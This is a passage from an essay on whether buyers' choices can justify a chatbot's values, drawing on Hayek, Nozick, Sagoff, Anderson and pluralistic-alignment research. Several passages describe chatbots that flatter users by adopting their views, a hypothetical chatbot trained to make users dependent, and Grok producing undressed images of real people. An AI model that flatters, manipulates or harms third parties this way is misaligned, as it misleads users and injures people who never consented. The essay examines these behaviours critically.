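The example so far assumes that the assistant gives everyone the same answers. If it instead adopts each user's own position, its distance from every user falls to zero. No chatbot can then be closer to any user, and the assistant already leads on quality. The branded chatbot is equally close only to a user at exactly 0.9, and even for that user it is worse by *g*. Its share is therefore zero whenever *g* is above zero, whether *t* is 4, 8 or 1,000.

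The branded share also falls sharply if the assistant moves only halfway to each user, from 28.75 to about 18.3 percent in the third row and to zero in the second and fourth. A buyer who cares strongly about values would have the same reason to stay with the assistant as a buyer who cares only about quality, and both would look the same in the sales figures.

Real assistants accommodate users unevenly. They have to learn or guess a user's views. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found that ChatGPT could do this from its memory of earlier chats, but some assistants refuse to take sides on abortion whatever the user thinks. Accommodation may also slow the drift between companies' models. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained models on ratings that identified each user's party. Mistral's model gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on about a fifth of the questions, while a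 Qwen model hardly changed. In the earlier tests with separate audiences, the Qwen model had moved furthest apart and Mistral's the least. Each model was run only once, so this could be chance, but it suggests that a model may serve both parties by changing its answers for each instead of moving toward one.

Branded chatbots that offer agreement, such as Arya, are the most vulnerable to competition from an assistant that adapts to its users' views. Magisterium AI would keep its advantage with Catholics who want the Church's answer, because an assistant that adapted to their own views could give a different one.

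Nor would more agreeable answers give someone who deleted ChatGPT over OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon a reason to come back.

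## Whether buyers' choices can justify a model's values

Even if chatbots differed clearly and buyers chose them for their values, those choices might not justify the values. One could defend the values on the modest claim that users make them legitimate by freely accepting them, or on the bolder claim that the values that win customers are also better than those a committee would choose.

### The case for the market

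The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) distinguishes two defenses of markets. One appeals to rights and holds that if a buyer owns her money and a seller owns his software, a law that stops them from trading infringes their freedom. The other appeals to consequences, such as wealth and innovation.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a famous argument of the second kind in a 1968 lecture, *Der Wettbewerb als Entdeckungsverfahren* ("Competition as a Discovery Procedure"). He said competition is worth having only because nobody knows in advance how it will turn out. It would be absurd to hold an exam or a sporting contest if the organizers already knew the winner. A market draws on the knowledge of everyone in it, not just planners, including much that people could never write down for an official. Longbeard's founder expected scholars and priests to use Magisterium AI, and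 learned only by selling it that people wanted advice about their own lives.

Hayek also wrote that an organization serves one ranking of goals, set by its managers, while a market has no such ranking, so people with opposed goals can each pursue their own. He warned that discovery fails where a majority can stop a few people from experimenting. He was writing about economic growth in poor countries, but the warning also applies to a single constitution for every AI model. If one company or government chose the values of all chatbots and chose badly, the mistake would affect every user, and no rival product would exist to expose it.

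Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) compares two methods of shaping a society, "design devices" and "filter devices". Using a design device means working out the best arrangement beforehand, while using a filter device means trying many arrangements and abandoning those that fail. According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), Nozick thought it "enormously unlikely" that anyone could design an ideal pattern for society, even if one existed. He proposed a framework in which people form very different communities and freely join or leave them. A market in chatbots resembles this framework, with products in place of communities.

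Nozick's model borrows the idea of the core from mathematical economics. An arrangement is in the core if no group of members could do better for themselves by breaking away with what they have. This does not require everyone's consent, because a group may dislike the arrangement but find it too expensive to leave. Suppose 50,000 people dislike every chatbot on sale, and each would pay $40 a year for one that shared their values. If such a chatbot costs $5 million a year to run, the $2 million a year they could raise together is not enough, and they will stay where they are. The market is then in the core, although 50,000 people object to what it offers them.

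Hayek and Nozick give good reasons for the modest claim, at least where people have real alternatives, but little support for the bolder one. Hayek denied that a market generally satisfies more important goals before less important ones. He said competition discovers temporary facts about particular circumstances, whereas science looks for general truths. A market can therefore show how many Catholics want a chatbot's advice on divorce and what they will pay for it, but not whether the Church is right about divorce. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) adds that if the results of competition are unpredictable, nobody can assume that they serve the common good. For example, a market in chatbots might show that people will pay for flattery.

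### From relativism to consumer choice

Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to some standard, such as a person's or a culture's. It can seem to hand the decision straight to buyers. If no values are correct for everyone, a committee has no business choosing them for everyone. The argument runs:

1. No values are correct for everyone.
2. Therefore buyers should decide which values chatbots have.

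The conclusion is about what people should do, but the first step isn't. That step is equally compatible with letting a king decide or drawing lots. The argument needs another premise, such as consumer sovereignty (people should get what they choose to buy) or toleration (nobody should impose values on people who reject them). Either premise creates a problem for the relativist. If toleration, for example, is correct for everyone, the first step is false. If it is correct only by some standards, people with other standards have no reason to accept the conclusion.

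In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), the philosopher Mark Sagoff describes economists who make a similar exception for themselves. They treat every value judgment as a mere preference except their own judgment that society should be efficient. They ask how much other people would pay for what they believe in, but defend efficiency with arguments. Sagoff was criticizing the view that values are only feelings, which differs from relativism, but anyone who says that all values are a matter of taste and then insists that consumer choice deserves respect makes the same exception.

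Relativists also have to say whose standard counts. If it is a culture's, then chatbots should presumably follow the culture's values, whatever individual customers prefer. The philosopher Iason Gabriel reasons in roughly this way in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He thinks it matters little in practice whether objective values exist, since developers can only align an AI with somebody's beliefs about value. Even if no objective values exist, he argues, shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate, so it may be prudent to align AI with those beliefs.

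The relativist's best reply is that toleration doesn't have to be correct for everyone. An argument needs only premises that its audience accepts, and many people already value toleration. Others have reason to agree to it as a truce. A Catholic and an atheist might each want every chatbot to share their views, but each would rather let people choose than risk the other side choosing for everyone. Neither has to think the other's values are as good as their own. The relativist can add that defenders of a committee also need a premise about who should rule, and that this premise is no better grounded than toleration.

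This reply is good, but it rests the case for consumer choice on the truce, so relativism is no longer needed. People who believe in objective values can also accept a truce, because officials make mistakes or because adults should run their own lives. But a group that is sure of winning has little reason to agree to one. Those who do agree will want protection as well as freedom, since neither the Catholic nor the atheist would let the other's chatbot falsely accuse them of crimes. The truce would therefore allow choice within agreed limits.

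Nozick wrote that the state's power to coerce gets whatever legitimacy it has from moral prohibitions that people may enforce. He meant those prohibitions to apply to everyone, so he wasn't relying on relativism. Bader points out that Nozick also meant his argument about utopia to support a minimal state without relying on any moral premises. That argument may persuade people who want room for their own way of life, but it is less likely to persuade someone who would do better by ruling others, because that person would need a moral reason not to.

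### Demand weighted by money

People with more money have more influence in a market, unlike in an election, where each adult has one vote. Sagoff quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who wrote that a system for maximizing wealth counts only preferences "backed up by money". Suppose 1,000 customers pay a chatbot company $200 a month each, and 9,000 others pay $20 each. The first group brings in $200,000 and the second $180,000. If the company can afford only one model and the groups want different values, it has a reason to side with the first group, though it is only a tenth of its customers. The survey figures on Claude, whose users are much richer than other Americans, suggest that this is a practical concern too.

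Defenders of the market can reply that voting also leaves people out. A party with 49 percent of the vote can end up with no power, while a company can stay in business by serving 2 percent of the public. They can add that many chatbots are free, and that Rozado spent less than $300 on the computing for RightWingGPT. A society that dislikes unequal buying power can also redistribute income and still let people choose their own chatbots. These arguments are fairly strong for anything a seller can vary cheaply, such as a system prompt or a library of documents. They are weaker for base models, which are so expensive to train that a few companies make them for everyone.

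Even equal incomes might not remove the objection. The philosopher Debra Satz (2023) considers a market in votes where everyone is fully informed, has equal bargaining power and gains from the trade. Such a market still seems wrong to most people, presumably because they think each citizen should have an equal say and should not be able to sell it. The comparison applies to chatbots only if their values are also a public decision.

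### Consumers and citizens

Sagoff argues that people look for what they want for themselves when they act as consumers, but consider what is right for the community when they act as citizens. He himself got some traffic tickets fixed, saving fifty dollars, then helped vote the corrupt judge out of office. He also bought drinks in disposable bottles while urging his state senator to ban them. A chatbot's user may likewise enjoy hearing that he is right about a quarrel with his brother, yet think it bad for the country if chatbots tell everyone they are right, and his subscription would reflect only the enjoyment.

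More fundamentally, Sagoff argues that questions of principle call for reasons. No amount of money will make three the square root of six. He mocks a textbook's claim that there is an "optimal number of abortions", which opponents could reduce to zero by outbidding everyone else. In *The Market and the Forum*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1986) draws a similar contrast between theories that treat politics as a compromise between fixed private interests, settled by secret ballot, and theories that treat it as a public activity, closer to a forum. People in a forum have to defend their views to those who disagree, whereas customers can cancel a subscription without explaining why.

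Some people do shop as citizens, however, including the many who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal. First Things' *Appreciating Chick-fil-A; Or, When Politics Recolonizes the Market* discusses the argument that a free market lets customers support a company's politics along with its product. The article expresses unease about this, because early supporters of free markets hoped that trade would make politics somewhat less bitter.

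The economist Michael Munger, in *Citizen or Consumer?*, objects to comparing consumers as they are with citizens as they ought to be. Real voters can be selfish and badly informed, and a single vote so rarely changes a result that they have little reason to study the issues. Cookson replies to Sagoff differently, arguing that welfare economics informs political decisions but does not make them. A legislature could likewise treat chatbot sales as evidence of what people want, but anyone who defends the market this way gives up the claim that buyers' choices settle which values a model should have.

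The most effective reply is that Sagoff was writing about decisions that have to be made for a whole group, while each person can choose a different chatbot. One of his main cases is benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. In 1977 the US Secretary of Labor cut the amount allowed in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. Workers in the same factory breathe the same air, so they need a common limit. But a Catholic who subscribes to Magisterium AI doesn't decide whether abortion is legal, or what her neighbor's chatbot says about it. Sagoff himself is happy to let markets settle how many yo-yos to make and whether pens have blue or black ink.

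His argument therefore defeats the bolder claim, since popularity can't make a chatbot's view of abortion correct. It is much weaker against the modest claim when each person picks a product for their own use, and somewhat stronger when people share a system, such as a widely used base model or America.gov.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1990), in *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, asks which goods belong on the market. Pomona College's *Anderson’s criticism of markets*, a course handout, lists the norms she thinks suit market goods. Under these norms, buyer and seller deal impersonally, and each looks after their own interests. Only the buyer enjoys the good. The seller responds to what customers want without asking whether they should want it. Unhappy customers leave ("exit") instead of arguing for a change ("voice").

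Some uses of chatbots fit these norms badly. The handout gives the example of medicine, where a for-profit firm may push doctors to perform unnecessary procedures on patients who can pay. Training a chatbot on users' ratings puts similar pressure on the medical or moral advice it gives. Anderson thinks citizens should govern schools by voice because schools train future citizens. The same could apply to a chatbot that teaches children, since a parent who takes her own child off it will still share a country with the children who keep using it.

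A defender can answer that selling something needn't corrupt it. Shops have sold Bibles for centuries, and Longbeard sells a chatbot without letting customers decide its doctrine. Voice can also work inside a market, as the complaints about Father Justin showed. Anderson's objection is therefore strongest against a company that uses only ratings and renewals to decide how its chatbot behaves.

### People who did not choose

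Economists can prove that an ideal market is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the proof assumes, among other things, that trades don't affect third parties. The people Grok undressed in pictures were third parties, and its users could not consent for them, however many of those users were satisfied.

According to a theorem by the economist Ronald Coase, people can solve such problems by bargaining, whoever starts with the legal rights, as long as bargaining takes no money, time or effort. That condition is far from met here, because a woman can't negotiate with every stranger who might type a request about her photograph. It would also be unjust to make her pay them to stop.

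Lawsuits are a more practical remedy because they can make the seller pay for the harm, and SpaceX has already set money aside for them. If victims can sue and win quickly enough, xAI has to consider their interests when it decides what Grok may do. But the protection then comes from a public rule that overrides what the buyer and seller agreed.

It is harder to decide which effects on other people should count against a buyer's choice. Suppose a man's chatbot tells him that the 2020 election was stolen, and his niece objects because his vote affects her. She could object to his newspaper and his church for the same reason, but a society that required her consent to what he reads would not be free. Gabriel warns against automatically counting people's preferences about how others behave, since this could restrict other people's freedom. Injury to an identifiable person is a much better reason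 to interfere than a relative's dislike of someone's beliefs. This distinction won't satisfy everybody, because people who think abortion is killing may consider a chatbot that helps a woman arrange one a party to the injury.

### When the chatbot changes its judges

Customers' approval is weak evidence for a chatbot's values if the chatbot has produced the approval. Suppose a user's views start at a distance *d* from the chatbot's, and each month she moves 5 percent of the remaining way toward it. After *n* months the distance is

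*d × 0.95ⁿ*

Suppose the gap between a user's views and her chatbot's shrinks by 5 percent each month. After one year it will be 54 percent of its original size, and after two years 29 percent. If she likes a chatbot better the closer it is to her views, she will grow happier with it although it hasn't changed. This would happen whatever the chatbot's values were, so two companies with opposite chatbots could both report rising satisfaction and say that their customers had endorsed their values.

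The 5 percent is invented, but in He, Horne and Nevo's experiment a single verdict from a chatbot, right or wrong, shifted people's trust in a headline. This is weaker evidence about values, because the participants had asked whether a report was true and so expected to learn something. One exchange probably can't affect everything a person's view of abortion rests on, and the experiment didn't test whether the changes lasted.

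Preferences can also adapt to what is available. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. Someone who has only used chatbots that dodge moral questions may stop expecting an answer, and her contentment wouldn't show that dodging is best. Gabriel adds that people sometimes choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction. For these reasons he doubts that the preferences people reveal by their behavior have much authority over what an AI should do.

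A defender of the market can point out that parents, teachers and books also change people's values, and that we don't dismiss an adult's convictions just because something influenced them. A reasonable test is whether she would keep a conviction after learning how she acquired it. She probably would if a chatbot had given her a good argument, but she might not if she found that its maker had trained it to make her dependent on it. The defender can add that voters and committee members use chatbots too, so moving the decision into politics wouldn't protect it from persuasion.

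That reply shows that influence alone doesn't cancel consent. But a seller, unlike a good teacher, profits when its customers become easier to keep. To test how serious this problem is, researchers could randomly assign people one of two chatbots for six months, then describe the values of both and let everyone choose between them for free. If most people stayed with the one they had been given, whichever it was, their choices would be weak evidence about its values. Comparing them with a second group, whose two chatbots differed only in name and tone, would show how much of this was habit.

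### Choice within limits

Many people who find both a free market and a central committee unattractive would let users choose their chatbot's values within limits that apply to every chatbot. Gabriel describes principles that let a user direct an AI within fixed constraints. His example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Gabriel wants fair principles, which people could endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, and doesn't think developers have to find the true ones.

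Nozick's framework also limits what people may do. In *E pluribus plurum*, Kukathas (2012) quotes Nozick's statement that the framework "is equivalent to the minimal state", and even a minimal state stops people from attacking or defrauding one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick held in a later book that a society may enforce only an "ethics of respect", a set of rights against interference. So a libertarian and a supporter of regulation can agree that chatbots need some limits but disagree about how many.

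Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model could serve people who disagree. Take the question of whether the death penalty is just:

- An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer, so it would set out the main positions for and against. If *W(x)* is the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*, the model's output is *W(x)*. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
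- A steerable model adopts the perspective it is asked to adopt. It would give a Catholic who asked for the Church's position the answer that the penalty is inadmissible.
- A distributional model reproduces the spread of opinion in a population. If 60 percent of the public supported the death penalty, the model would support it in about 60 percent of its answers.

Steerable pluralism is the form of pluralism closest to consumer choice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as a form of it, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) says it emphasizes "user sovereignty". Steerable pluralism needs outside limits, because a model that can adopt any perspective can adopt a Nazi's.

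Users also need to know that a steerable model has adopted the values they asked for. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models follow a particular organization's decision-making process. In one field, the models' final answers were about equally accurate even though the models differed greatly in how well they followed that process. A parish that checked only the answers could therefore approve a model that reached them for the wrong reasons and might depart from the parish's principles in an unfamiliar case. Consent to a chatbot's values is worth less when the person consenting can't tell which values the chatbot is applying.

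Under Overton pluralism, a model leaves out unreasonable answers, but researchers describe this limit in two ways. Sorensen and colleagues speak of "reasonable" answers, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) refers to a "socially acceptable window". What is acceptable and what is reasonable can differ widely, as they did in societies that accepted slavery. A pollster could find out which views are acceptable, and majority opinion would then set the limits, but somebody has to judge the arguments to find out which views are reasonable.

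### Who sets the limits

Buyers' choices can't set a chatbot's limits, because the limits forbid things that some buyers want, such as a fake nude picture of a neighbor. Inserra's point that users can always switch explains why nobody else needs to decide what a user reads, but not who may decide for the neighbor.

The question of who decides a model's values has therefore become a question of who sets the limits. A skeptic could ask who gave those people their authority, then who authorized the people who gave it, and so on. Every theory of government faces this regress, and it is no reason to prefer the market, which also depends on laws that somebody made. The change of question can still help because the new question is narrower, and people who will never agree about divorce can agree that a chatbot should not fake nude pictures of strangers.

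People will still disagree about some of the limits. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany and France but legal in the United States, so Arya's reported instructions would break the limits in some countries but not in others. People also disagree about whether a chatbot should be forbidden to help a woman find an abortion clinic or required to help her.

Developers now set most of the limits. They know their models best and can act within hours, but the public has no vote over their decisions. A legislature has to pass its rules openly, and voters can replace its members. But a majority can also use limits to silence its opponents. An executive order that names DEI as its only example of dogma carries that danger. Courts move slowly, but they usually require a particular person to prove an injury, which makes it harder for them to ban an opinion just because it is unpopular.

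The right body to set a limit may depend on the kind of limit. Courts and legislatures already handle defamation, fraud and sexual images of children, and can do so when a chatbot is involved. A rule that sellers must disclose their system prompts would help buyers choose without making the choice for them. The case for public limits is weakest for the moral and political opinions a chatbot may express, because officials would then be making the decision that the truce was supposed to leave to users.

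The people who set the limits can't justify them by pointing to sales. A woman who dislikes her chatbot's values can switch to another chatbot, but every chatbot sold in her country has to obey the same limits. The people who set those limits therefore owe her an explanation and a real chance to get the limits changed.
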